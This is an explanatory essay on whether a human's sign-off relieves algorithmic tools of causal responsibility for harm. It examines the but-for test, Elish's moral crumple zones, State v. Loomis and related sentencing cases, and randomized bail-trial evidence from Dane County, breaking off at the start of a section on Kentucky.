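# Human Sign-off as a Defense Against Attributing Harm to Algorithmic Recommendations

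## What does it mean to say that a human, not the algorithm, made the decision?

Courts, police forces, insurers and welfare agencies use software that scores people, ranks them or searches for their faces. Often a person looks at the software's output and formally approves a decision, a step called human sign-off. When the decision harms someone, the organizations that built or used the software may offer the sign-off defense, which is that a human made the final decision, so the output did not cause the harm.

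The following example is invented but combines features of real cases. A county court uses a tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date. The tool flags a warehouse worker as high risk, partly because a database has merged his record with that of another man with the same name. The magistrate has the score, the charge sheet and a note of one missed hearing six years earlier. She signs a detention order after a four-minute hearing. The man spends three weeks in jail and loses his job before his lawyer finds the mix-up. The county responds that the magistrate jailed him and that its software has never jailed anyone.

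That answer is true, but it could mean several things.

### Authority, cause and blame

When the county says that a human made the decision, it may mean that the law gave only the magistrate the power to detain. It may mean that her own judgment, and not the score, explains why the man went to jail. Or it may mean that she should answer for what happened. Because the same words can express a claim about authority, cause or blame, people easily shift from one to another.

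Authority is the easiest to establish. A statute or job description settles who has it, usually before anything has gone wrong. Since it is settled in advance, it explains very little about a particular case. A magistrate who signs every high-risk order unread has the same authority as one who spends an hour on each file, but contributes less judgment. Having authority over a decision therefore doesn't imply having caused it.

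A person who helped cause a harm is also not necessarily to blame for it. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) proposes checking whether a person could in practice have acted differently, and whether she understood the situation well enough, before holding her morally responsible for a failure. The magistrate's signature helped put the man in jail, and she could have refused to sign, but she probably could not have known that the database had confused two men.

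Ordinary language makes it easy to confuse explaining an event with attributing responsibility for it, because people use the word "cause" for both. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* distinguishes these uses and notes that lawyers often do both at once. A county official who says "the magistrate caused this" may be explaining what happened, blaming the magistrate, or both.

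### What counts as a cause

In these cases, a tool produces an output, a person makes a decision with that output in view, and the decision harms someone. Ross and Herman, reporters at the health news outlet STAT, described a real example. An algorithm from naviHealth, a company that manages care after hospital stays, predicted that a patient named Walter would need 16.6 days in a facility. Two days before the denial of payment, a naviHealth medical director cited that estimate when asserting that Walter no longer met Medicare's coverage criteria. The citation proves that the director had the estimate in view, but not that the director would have decided otherwise without it. People who use the sign-off defense dispute this link between output and decision.

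The usual test for such a link is the but-for test, under which something is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on legal causation frames the test as whether the victim would have suffered the harm but for the defendant's action. The U.S. Supreme Court used the same standard in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), a case about employers who fired gay and transgender workers. As the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Ruling Protects LGBTQ and Transgender Employees Against Discrimination* explains, the Court changed one thing at a time to see whether the outcome changed. An event can have several but-for causes, and under the statute at issue an employer could not escape liability by pointing to another contributing factor.

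If the magistrate would have released the warehouse worker had his score been low, then the score is a but-for cause of his detention. Her signature is also a but-for cause, since he would have gone home without it. The detention can have both causes, so the fact that she made the decision doesn't refute the claim that the score changed it.

The but-for test has a gap when either of two causes would have been enough alone. If a court rule requires detention for anyone with either a high score or a missed hearing, and the man has both, he would still be detained without one of them. Neither is a but-for cause, yet it would be odd to conclude that nothing caused his detention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that when two wrongdoers each do enough to produce a harm alone, Anglo-American courts hold both liable. The wider term "contributing cause" is useful here. It means one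 of several things that together produced the outcome, and it need not have been enough alone.

### How much did the person rely on it?

Reliance is the extent to which a person's decision would have differed had the algorithm's output been different or absent. It is easy to confuse with the agreement rate, which is the share of cases in which the human decision matches the recommendation, whatever the reason. The same agreement rate can occur with very different levels of reliance. Suppose a reviewer reads 100 files and agrees with the tool on 95. If she would have reached all the same results without the tool, her reliance is zero. If she would have matched the tool in only 70 files when working alone, its output changed at least 25 of her decisions.

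An override, meaning a human decision that departs from the recommendation, does not prove that the human decided independently either. If a reviewer would have allowed a patient 30 days of care but settles on 20 after seeing the tool's estimate of 16, she has overridden the tool and also relied on it.

Relying on a tool can be reasonable. A doctor who changes her mind because of an accurate blood test is right to rely on it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequately weighing other evidence, is one reason people rely on outputs when they should not, but a person can rely heavily on a tool without this bias.

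### The defense at its strongest

A careful reviewer is a better test of the defense than the bored official with a rubber stamp whom critics often picture. In the strongest version of the defense, the reviewer had other evidence that the tool neither produced nor shaped. She had time to think and was free to reject the recommendation without penalty. She would also have made the same decision if the output had been different or missing.

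Suppose the magistrate has a sworn report that the man bought a one-way ticket abroad after his arrest, rejects the tool's advice in a third of her cases without anyone complaining, and wrote down her reasons for detaining him before she opened the score. Then the score played no part in her decision, and the county is right to say that it did not cause the detention. An error in the score would still be worth fixing, but it would not be the reason this man spent three weeks in jail.

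The last condition, that she would have decided the same way without the output, matters most because it is the only one that directly addresses but-for cause. She could have been free to override the output and still have been persuaded by it not to. Other evidence could have supported her decision even if she ignored that evidence. However, the last condition concerns a hearing that never took place, and a defendant can assert it after the fact more easily than the others.

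*A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, a Eurasia Review opinion piece on police face recognition, proposes a related test, which is to remove the algorithm's suggestion and ask what reliable, independently obtained evidence still connects the person to the offense. This is a good test of whether an arrest was justified but an incomplete test of what caused it, because a detective may have plenty of independent evidence and still have acted on the match.

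The law reaches a similar conclusion in its own way. A later human act can sometimes break the causal chain and relieve whoever acted earlier, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists strict conditions for this. The later person must act voluntarily, without coercion, and independently of any motive that the earlier party supplied. She must also be highly culpable, which usually requires intent and sometimes recklessness; negligence is not enough. A magistrate who carelessly trusts a bad score looks negligent at worst. The conscientious magistrate of the strong version has done nothing culpable, so the doctrine is little help to the county in that case either. The county would do better to argue, as a matter of fact, that the score made no difference.

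A separate argument for insisting that a human decided concerns accountability rather than causation. If officials could answer every complaint by blaming the computer, nobody would be accountable. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed blaming the computer among the barriers to accountability in 1996. The worry is fair, because a magistrate, unlike a risk score, can give reasons, face an appeal and lose her post. But the argument shows only that she must answer for her decision, not that the score had no influence on her. A county can hold her fully accountable while admitting that the score influenced her.

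### Elish's moral crumple zone

The opposite worry is that the official is used to excuse the algorithm. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) is the best-known statement of this worry. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to the machine absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation, even though that person may have had little control over the machine.

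One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps that the automated system had started, and newspapers blamed the accident on human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe but kept the reactor running.

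Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software failed to recognize a woman walking her bicycle across the road, and Uber's autonomous mode had disabled the Volvo's own safety features, which would probably have stopped the car. The safety driver was looking down. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. She later pleaded guilty, and *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* notes that, although she was certainly negligent, she alone carried criminal liability.

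This argument allows that the humans caused the harm. Elish says that she offers no new account of what caused the accidents, and that her subject is public perception of blame, not legal liability. She accepts that the operators' actions led to the accident at Three Mile Island and made it worse. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), on military teams of humans and AI systems, describes the operator in a crumple zone as potentially blameworthy but unable to have caused the harm without the surrounding technology. That is correct, but a driver who causes a crash also could not have done so without the car, even if its brakes were perfect. The description shows that the technology was necessary to the harm but leaves open whether it was at fault.

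Elish's cases show that who gets blamed is poor evidence of what caused the harm. Headlines blamed the operators while engineers were still working out what the instruments had displayed. If a newspaper, or even a court, blames the magistrate for the warehouse worker's detention, the score may still have contributed to it.

People tend to blame the nearest human, but not always. Elish's own counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Press reports blamed the computer because inquiries had already traced the fault to software. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018) reports experiments in which participants gave machine drivers substantial blame, often as much as they gave human drivers in the same role. However, *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026)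 cites studies in which people blamed humans for crashes even when automation had limited the humans' ability to intervene.

It is unclear how far these cases carry over to magistrates and detectives. Pilots and safety drivers watch a machine that acts by itself and may have seconds to correct it, while a magistrate or detective performs the harmful act personally and often has hours or days. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) describes a closer parallel, in which an operator takes the blame for approving a triage category that the operator could not check. Whether a given official was in that position has to be established case by case. Elish cites research in which pilots' awareness fell as automation increased, and other work on how skills fade. Those findings concern people who monitor machines, not people who read scores, but they are a reason not to assume that a human in the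 loop is exercising judgment.

### Who invokes the defense, and what they gain

Police agencies use the human sign-off defense in more than one form. In 2024 officers arrested Robert Dillon, a Florida man, after face recognition software returned his photograph in a search for someone who had tried to lure a child at a restaurant more than 300 miles from his home. Dillon sued several agencies, including the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs the system. Pinellas replied that liability "rests solely with any officer" who arrested someone based on a face search alone, according to Hipos and Yu's (2026) report for ABC News, *Man sues law enforcement*. Biometric Update's *US police facial recognition pioneer blames user error for wrongful arrest* quotes Pinellas describing the affair as "a people problem." This is a claim about blame, and it is hard to reconcile with any denial that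 the search caused the arrest, since an officer who arrests a man solely because his face came up in a search has relied on the search completely. Pinellas benefits considerably if liability stops with the arresting officer, because it can then keep supplying all 221 agencies that have access to its system, according to Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*.

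The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office made the causal claim instead. After Jalil Richardson spent nearly three months in jail over a car theft he did not commit, the office said it was wrong to assume that face recognition had been "the deciding factor" in his arrest. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026) found only one other investigative technique on record, a photo lineup. Even if the office's statement is true, face recognition could still have been a but-for cause of the arrest.

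Saying that a human made the decision distances vendors from the results of their products. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that "human-in-the-loop" arrangements move liability to users while providers disclaim the resulting harms. Its example is a nurse who takes the blame for missing a chatbot's dangerous drug recommendation. A company can build the arrangement into the product. Elish recounts a 2015 Tesla proposal under which the driver would "sign off" on each automated lane change by clicking the turn signal. In health insurance, vendor and insurer can belong to the same corporate group. UnitedHealth Group owns naviHealth, and Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* reports that a spokesperson for Optum, another part of the group, said naviHealth's prediction tool is "used as a guide" and not to make coverage determinations. A tool used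 only as a guide can still affect whose claims are denied.

A human reviewer's name on a denial also helps an insurer argue to regulators that it followed federal guidance on algorithms. Senator Richard Blumenthal (2025), in a letter to UnitedHealthcare, cited that guidance, which lets an algorithm assist with coverage decisions in Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of Medicare, but does not let a larger data set replace the individual patient's history. Two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) wrote that each insurer under investigation insisted that final denials had to come from human reviewers, although the subcommittee had documented ways staff may have felt pressure to follow the algorithm.

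Courts have a different interest because the human whose independence is in question is a judge. If the judge remains the decision-maker, a court can keep using a score whose inner workings the defendant cannot examine. The Wisconsin Supreme Court did roughly this in *State v. Loomis* (2016), allowing a judge to consider a proprietary risk score at sentencing if it was not the determinative factor.

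## What did State v. Loomis decide about the judge and the risk score?

In 2013 prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, charged Eric Loomis with five offenses because they believed he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied any part in the shooting and said he had driven the car only afterwards. As Justice Ann Walsh Bradley (2016) recounts in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, the majority opinion in his later appeal, he pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges: attempting to flee a traffic officer and operating a vehicle without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other three but had them "read in," a Wisconsin practice that lets the sentencing judge consider the conduct behind dismissed charges.

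The judge, Scott Horne, ordered a presentence investigation report, which gives a court background on the defendant. The report came with Loomis's results from COMPAS, a proprietary tool that the company Northpointe designed to help corrections staff place offenders and plan their treatment. COMPAS rates a person from one to ten on pretrial risk, general reoffending risk and violent reoffending risk. Loomis scored high on all three. These scores compare a person with a group of people who have similar histories and don't give the odds that this particular person will commit another crime. In the report, the Department of Corrections also warned that judges should not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how harsh a sentence to give.

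The prosecutor used the scores for sentencing anyway. She did not recommend a particular term, but told the judge that the COMPAS report showed a high risk of violence and reoffending, and that these were "factors in determining the appropriate sentence."

Horne spent most of his remarks on matters other than the risk score. Wisconsin's attorney general and solicitor general attached the transcript to their *Brief in Opposition* (Schimel and Tseytlin, 2017), and it shows that he went through Loomis's record at length. Loomis had left prison in December and was in trouble again by February. He had twice lost his release on supervision for breaking its terms. A woman who had worked with him in sex offender treatment thought he had put little effort into it. Horne also did not believe his account of the shooting. The judge mentioned COMPAS only after going through all this, telling Loomis that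 it identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community." In the next sentence he ruled out probation because the crime was serious and because Loomis's history, his record on supervision and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized" suggested an extremely high risk of reoffending.

The judge sentenced Loomis to consecutive prison terms of two years for fleeing and four years for the car charge, followed by five years of supervision in the community. The total was eleven years, out of a maximum of seventeen and a half for the two charges.

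### What the court allowed and what it barred

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that the judge's use of COMPAS had denied him due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. He gave three reasons. He could not check whether his scores were accurate, because Northpointe treats the COMPAS formula as a trade secret. The scores describe groups, while a defendant has a right to an individualized sentence. And COMPAS takes gender into account.

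The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis, and no justice dissented. On accuracy, Bradley accepted that Loomis could not examine how COMPAS weighs its inputs, but pointed out that he could read and correct the 21 questions and answers about his criminal record, such as his twelve earlier arrests. On individual sentencing, she reasoned that a score considered with other information gives a judge a fuller picture, and that judges should depart from it when it does not fit the person. The corrections department expected staff to disagree with a tool like COMPAS in about 10% of cases. On gender, the court thought that a tool that ignored differences between men's and women's reoffending rates would misclassify both. It also thought Loomis had not shown that Horne relied on gender.

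The court then set rules for future cases. A judge may use a COMPAS score to help find low-risk offenders who could avoid prison, to assess whether an offender can be supervised safely and effectively in the community, and to set the terms of probation or supervision. A judge may not use it to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. Even when assessing whether community supervision would be safe and effective, the judge may not treat the score as the determinative factor. The judge must also explain what other factors independently support the sentence.

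These rules are hard to keep apart in practice. When a judge is choosing between prison and probation, finding that officials cannot safely supervise a man in the community comes very close to deciding to imprison him. Horne explained at the hearing that a Wisconsin judge has to start from probation and give reasons for rejecting it, and the risk tools were among his reasons. This could count as a permitted use (assessing whether supervision would work) or a barred one (deciding on prison). When the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* turns to Loomis's own sentence, the test it applies to all of these questions is whether the score was determinative. On that reading, a judge may let a score count toward imprisonment as long as something else counts too.

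The court also required a written notice in every presentence report that includes a COMPAS assessment. Besides the limits on use, the notice must tell the judge that:

- Northpointe has kept secret how it weighs factors and works out scores;
- scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have raised the question whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
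- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring as populations change;
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

Horne had sentenced Loomis without most of this information, since the court wrote the list three years later. The justices excused him because the cautions are meant to stop judges from giving a score too much weight, and they concluded that he had given this one "little or no weight."

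*State v. Loomis* was a ruling on fair procedure. Loomis wanted a new hearing before a judge who would not use COMPAS. He did not sue Northpointe or the Department of Corrections for damages, and nobody asked the court to decide who had caused him harm. A Wisconsin defendant who says that a judge relied on an improper factor must also prove it by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in an ordinary civil claim. The case therefore did not decide whether a judge's decision cuts off a vendor's liability. But the ruling does rest in part on a factual claim that closely resembles one about causation, that Loomis would have received the same sentence without the score.

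### Considering a score and relying on it

In *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, Chief Justice Patience Drake Roggensack agreed with the result but worried that people would misread it. The lower court had asked whether a judge may *rely* on COMPAS. The majority answered that a judge may *consider* it, but sometimes used the two words interchangeably. Roggensack wanted them kept distinct because, in her view, a judge who relies on COMPAS for a sentence violates due process. Using a 1974 dictionary, she defined relying on something as being dependent on it or placing full confidence in it, and considering something as observing, contemplating or weighing it.

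Roggensack's definitions clearly separate a judge who sets a sentence to match the bar chart, and so relies on it, from one who glances at the chart and puts it aside, and so considers it. They are harder to apply to a judge who weighs the score together with the crime and the defendant's record, finds the decision close, and lets the score decide it. She considered the score, because she weighed it, and she didn't place full confidence in it. But her sentence did depend on it, because she would have chosen a different one without it. Under these definitions she both considered the score and relied on it, and her case matters most for anyone who wants to know whether the score caused the outcome.

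Justice Shirley Abrahamson, also concurring in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, would have required any judge who considers a risk tool to set out on the record its strengths, its weaknesses and its relevance to the person being sentenced. She explained that at oral argument the justices had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS works, and "few answers were available." Northpointe had offered to file a brief explaining its product, but the court refused it over her dissent, although she thought the court "needed all the help it could get."

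Her proposal was mainly about giving appeal courts something to review, but it would also help with causation. A judge who must explain at the hearing what a score adds to the rest of the file has to commit to that explanation before anyone has challenged the sentence. The majority's rule only requires the judge to state the *other* factors that support the sentence, which she can do without explaining what the score contributed.

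### How a score can contribute without deciding

A risk score can be "not determinative" and still be a but-for cause of imprisonment. Suppose that a judge needs, in effect, ten points of concern before she will reject probation. The crime supplies five points, the defendant's record three and the risk score three. The score can't decide the matter alone, but without it the total would be only eight and the judge would grant probation.

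If the record is worse and supplies six points, crime and record together come to eleven, and the man goes to prison whatever his risk score. No combination of factors needs the risk score in order to reach ten points. The judge may have looked at the score, mentioned it and felt reassured by it, but there is little reason to call it even a contributing cause.

In a third, more awkward version, the crime, the record and the score supply five points each, so any two are enough. No single factor is a but-for cause, as with the court rule under which either a high score or a missed hearing meant detention. But the score is as plausibly a contributing cause as the other two factors.

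Judges don't add up points, but all three versions satisfy the Wisconsin rule against determinative scores, even though the score had a completely different effect in each. A court that finds a score "not determinative" rules out only the case in which the score decided the outcome by itself, without saying which of the remaining cases applies.

The court allowed judges to use a low score to divert someone from prison. That use only makes sense if some people avoid prison who would have gone there with a higher score. So the court must have accepted that properly used scores would change some outcomes, and it tried to limit which ones and how.

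Other good reasons for a sentence can defeat a but-for claim, but only if the judge would have imposed the same sentence because of them. The duty to state independent supporting factors does not quite test for this, because a judge can meet it by listing factors that could justify the sentence, without showing that they would have led that particular judge to the same sentence. When the defendant has a long criminal record, such factors are nearly always available. A judge whom a high score has moved from three years to four can still find enough in the file to support four.

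The independence of the other factors also matters. Horne later said that he had used COMPAS to corroborate what he already thought. Bradley noted that its risk scores rest largely on criminal history, which Horne had in front of him. When he took the scores as support for his view of Loomis's record, he was to a considerable extent counting the same record again. Abrahamson cited a 2014 study in which a model with four facts (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests) predicted later arrests as well as COMPAS did. That makes the scores poor corroboration, but it also makes Horne's account easier to believe, since a judge who knows those facts could well reach the same opinion of a defendant without software.

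### What the judge said afterwards

Horne gave that account at a hearing on Loomis's request for a new sentence. A defense expert, the psychologist David Thompson, had just testified that COMPAS was not designed for decisions about incarceration and that judges using it run a "tremendous risk" of overestimating how dangerous someone is. Horne agreed that risk tools raise legitimate issues in settings where they carry real weight, such as bail, but denied that this was such a case. According to the federal government's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* (Wall, Blanco et al., 2017), he called the assessment "simply corroborative" and said that leaving it out "would not have affected the decision in any way."

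This is close to the strongest form of the sign-off defense, and it comes from the person who made the decision. The justices accepted it. Wisconsin's lawyers, Schimel and Tseytlin, went further and wrote that Horne had based the sentence "entirely upon independent considerations." That is hard to reconcile with the transcript at the back of their own brief, in which Horne gives the risk tools as one of his reasons for ruling out probation. He may have been wrong about his own reasons on one occasion or the other, or he may have named the tools out of thoroughness when they made no difference. But at sentencing he described a decision in which COMPAS played a part.

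Horne's later statement deserves some weight, because he knew better than anyone what had been on his mind. He had discussed the crime and the record for several pages of transcript before mentioning COMPAS, and the justices thought the rest of the transcript supported his statement. Loomis's lawyer also conceded on appeal that he would not have contested the same sentence if the judge had never mentioned the tool, but argued that a court should never consider it.

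There is also reason to be cautious about Horne's account, because he gave it after Loomis had challenged the sentence, when a different answer would have meant admitting an error and probably redoing the hearing. This matters even if he was honest, since nobody, including Horne, could observe how the hearing would have gone if he had not seen the scores. His late mention of COMPAS doesn't prove much either. The scores came with the presentence report, so he could have read them before he spoke, and they could have influenced how he read everything else. A defendant has almost no way to disprove such an account by clear and convincing evidence. Field studies find that risk scores have modest effects on judges on average, which mildly supports Horne's account, but an average can't establish what happened in one courtroom.

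Better evidence comes from the other participants' recommendations, which Horne summarized before passing sentence but the justices did not discuss. The Department of Corrections recommended a year and a half of confinement on one count and two to three years on the other, not counting any increase for repeat offending. Loomis's lawyer asked for a year and a half, and the writer of an alternative presentence report recommended a year and a half plus time in the county jail. The prosecutor made no recommendation. Nobody who made one proposed probation. Loomis would therefore very likely have gone to prison even without the scores, and Horne's claim is convincing on the one decision for which he cited them.

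It is less convincing on the length of the sentence. Horne imposed two years and four years, more than the department had recommended on either count. He said the sentences reflected the gravity of the crime, "the risk that you pose to the public" and the ten years that prosecutors were seeking for the other man in the car. He did not mention COMPAS again, and he had plenty of other grounds for thinking Loomis a risk. He also treated the use of the stolen car in a shooting as a serious aggravating factor, which might fully explain why he exceeded the recommendations. But a few minutes earlier he had cited the tools as evidence that Loomis was a risk to the public. Only his own word, not the transcript, rules out the possibility that they added some months.

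### Paul Zilly's sentence

Another Wisconsin judge gave the opposite answer. Paul Zilly had stolen a push lawnmower and some tools in Barron County. According to Bruce Murphy in Urban Milwaukee, the prosecutor recommended a year in county jail followed by supervision, and Zilly's lawyer agreed to a plea deal. But Judge James Babler also had Zilly's COMPAS results, which rated him a high risk for violent reoffending, and sent him to prison.

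ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (2016) made the case well known. A public defender appealed and called Tim Brennan, who had created the score, as a witness. According to the article's text as republished by Outlook India, Brennan testified that he had not designed his software for sentencing. He had at first wanted to stay away from the courts and, though he had softened over time, still disliked the idea of COMPAS "being the sole evidence that a decision would be based upon." Babler then reduced Zilly's sentence and reportedly said that he would have given him a shorter one in the first place without COMPAS.

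If that report is right, the score was a but-for cause of part of Zilly's time in prison, even though Babler signed the order and had full authority to ignore the score. The score could have lengthened the sentence without being determinative. Babler also knew about the thefts and Zilly's long struggle with methamphetamine, so Brennan's worry about a score being the sole evidence may not have applied.

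The sentencing recommendations distinguish the two cases more reliably than the judges' own accounts do. Zilly's prosecutor had asked for a year in the county jail, but Zilly got prison. In Loomis's case, everyone who made a recommendation had already asked for confinement. Babler was admitting something against his own interest, which is a reason to trust him more than Horne, but both judges were reconstructing their thinking after a challenge. Babler had also just heard the tool's creator disown its use in sentencing, and a judge who has decided to cut a sentence might overstate how much a discredited score had influenced it.

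The comparison also shows a weakness in the *Loomis* rules. They would have made Babler's original sentence improper, because the score affected its severity, but an appeal court would know this only because Babler admitted it. If he had said that COMPAS merely reinforced his view of a troubled man with a drug habit, and listed the other factors, he would have sounded much like Horne.

### *Malenchik* and the U.S. Supreme Court

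Wisconsin's supreme court was the second state high court to look closely at the use of risk scores in sentencing. The first was Indiana's, in *Malenchik v. State* (2010), where a trial judge had considered a defendant's scores on two assessment tools. As Wall and colleagues summarize the ruling, scores may inform a judge's decision but do not replace it. The Indiana justices upheld the sentence because the scores had only supplemented other evidence that independently supported it. They also said that scores are not meant to count as aggravating or mitigating circumstances or to set the total length of a sentence, though a judge may use them in deciding how someone serves it.

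Bradley drew on this reasoning, and both rulings share its weakness, which is that evidence can independently support a sentence without being what led the judge to impose it. Indiana's distinction between length and manner is somewhat easier to apply than Wisconsin's rules, because a judge can say which part of a sentence the score affected. It also makes the score's influence explicit, since a score that may shape how someone serves a sentence may change what happens to that person.

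*Malenchik* was also decided under state law, while Loomis brought a federal due process claim. Indiana later validated a publicly available assessment tool. With a public tool, a defendant can see which facts went into the score and how much each one counted, and can therefore calculate how correcting an error would change the score. Loomis could correct the entries, but he could not tell how a correction would affect his score.

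Loomis asked the U.S. Supreme Court to hear his case. In March 2017 the Court invited the federal government to give its view, and the government advised against taking the case. Writing for the government, Wall and colleagues agreed that risk scores at sentencing raise new constitutional questions that the Court might eventually want to answer. But they argued that too few courts had considered those questions, that Wisconsin had approved COMPAS only for narrow purposes, and that the Wisconsin justices had never settled how the tool uses gender. They added that any constitutional error was "likely harmless." An appeals court treats a sentencing error as harmless if the record makes clear that the judge would have imposed the same sentence without it. This is in effect a but-for test, and the main evidence that Loomis would have failed it was Horne's statement at the second hearing.

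The U.S. Supreme Court denied the petition on June 26, 2017. A denial does not endorse the lower court's decision. *Loomis* remained the law in Wisconsin but did not bind courts in other states, which could adopt its rules, tighten them or choose different ones. Wall and colleagues suggested that a harder case might arise if a state refused to let a defendant see the facts about him that went into the score, built the score into a sentencing grid, or used it to set a presumptive term. If the score set the starting point, a judge would find it much harder to say that the sentence would have been exactly the same without it.

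## Do risk scores change what judges decide?

The judge who sentenced Eric Loomis said that leaving out the COMPAS scores would have changed nothing, and nobody can repeat the hearing to check. But researchers can take large numbers of cases and compare the decisions judges made with a score or recommendation to those they made in similar cases without one. The difference measures how much the judges relied on this information as a group. The most informative studies cover bail hearings in Wisconsin and Kentucky and felony sentencing in Virginia.

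### The Dane County trial

Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a randomized trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, apparently the first such trial of a risk tool in real courtrooms. The PSA uses a person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime before their case ends. A second formula combines these scores with local policy to recommend either release on a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return, or cash bail, which the person must deposit before release. Court commissioners made the decisions, though most accounts of the trial call them judges.

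In the randomized experiment reported in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), clerks calculated the PSA for every case but gave the judge a printout of the scores and recommendation only if the case number ended in an even digit. Prosecutors could not steer cases into either group, because a single clerk assigned the numbers in sequence. In both groups the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the defendant's job, family and record.

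The first analyses used 1,891 cases from the trial's first year. Imai and colleagues counted 705 signature bonds in the 943 cases without the PSA and 705 in the 948 cases with it, so the PSA had almost no average effect on whether the judge chose a signature bond or cash bail.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that judges agreed with the tool in 69.9% of cases when they had not seen its recommendation and 75.5% when they had. Discussions of this trial often mention the first figure. A judge cannot rely on a recommendation she has never seen, so most of the agreement arose because her decision and the tool's recommendation were based on similar criminal records. Only the increase of 5.6 percentage points is evidence of reliance. It is nearly three times its standard error of 2.0 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

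If the judge agreed with the tool more often, it may seem odd that the number of signature bonds stayed the same. The explanation is that she moved in both directions. Ben-Michael and colleagues' counts give the following shares of people who had to post cash bail:

| PSA recommendation | Judge did not see it | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| Signature bond | 15% | 11% |
| All cases | 25% | 26% |

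Seeing the recommendation made the judge harsher when it was cash bail and slightly more lenient when it was a signature bond, and these changes nearly cancelled out in the total. The PSA may also have had opposite, offsetting effects on women and men. In Imai and colleagues' data, the share of women who got a signature bond rose from 79% to 84% when the judge had the PSA, while the share of men fell from 74% to 72%. They call the evidence on gender only suggestive, and the trial included just 400 women.

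### What exactly did not change

Ben-Michael and colleagues mainly asked whether the recommendations made the judge's decisions more accurate. They counted two kinds of error. A false negative is a signature bond for someone who then misbehaves, and a false positive is cash bail for someone who would have behaved well on a signature bond. They also combined the two into an overall misclassification rate. They found no statistically significant change in any of these three measures for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes.

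False positives are hard to count because nobody can observe whether a person who had to post cash bail would have come to court on a signature bond. Randomization still lets researchers estimate the difference in errors between the two halves of the trial, without knowing the total in either. Each half should contain about the same share of people who would miss court if they got a signature bond. If more of them get one in the half with the PSA, the judge has made that many more false negatives and that many fewer correct decisions to require cash. The same reasoning applies to false positives among the people who would have turned up.

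The raw numbers were close. Among people with signature bonds, 218 missed court without the PSA and 221 with it. The figures were 211 and 202 for new crimes, and 36 and 44 for new violent crimes.

A risk score can change a judge's decisions without changing how many errors she makes, so this result does not show that she ignored the tool. Suppose a high score leads her to require cash from a man she would otherwise have released, and who would have behaved well. A low score leads her to release another harmless man from whom she would otherwise have required cash. She makes as many errors as before, but the score has changed what happened to both men. Accuracy matters to a county deciding whether to buy the tool, but the relevant question for the sign-off defense is whether the decision changed.

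In the trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) found modest but statistically significant shifts in decisions toward the recommendations. For example, among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 58% got a signature bond without the PSA, compared with 45% with it. Most of the difference was a shift to low cash bail ($500 or less).

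They found no significant effect on new crimes, violent crimes, missed court dates, days in jail before the case ended or racial fairness. They suspect this is because the PSA did not sort people by risk very well in Dane County and bail had little influence on behavior. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on low cash bail. The result for days in jail limits how much harm the tool could have done on average, but some people may still have spent longer in jail because of their scores while others spent less.

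Griffin and colleagues also mention that the prosecutor and the defense lawyer received the PSA whenever the judge did. A score could therefore have affected the outcome by changing what the prosecutor asked for. A judge could have truthfully said that she ignored the score and still have followed a request that the prosecutor had based on it. The trial has an advantage over asking the judge because it measures the score's combined effect through the judge and the prosecutor.

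### A recommendation without new information in Kentucky

The Dane County judge received the scores and the recommendation together, so the trial cannot separate their effects. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studies Kentucky, where it was possible to separate them. Pretrial officers there scored arrested people from 0 to 24 using a checklist and converted the total into a low, moderate or high risk level. An officer then phoned a judge, described the person and the alleged offense, and could mention the risk level. The judge usually decided on bail within a few minutes.

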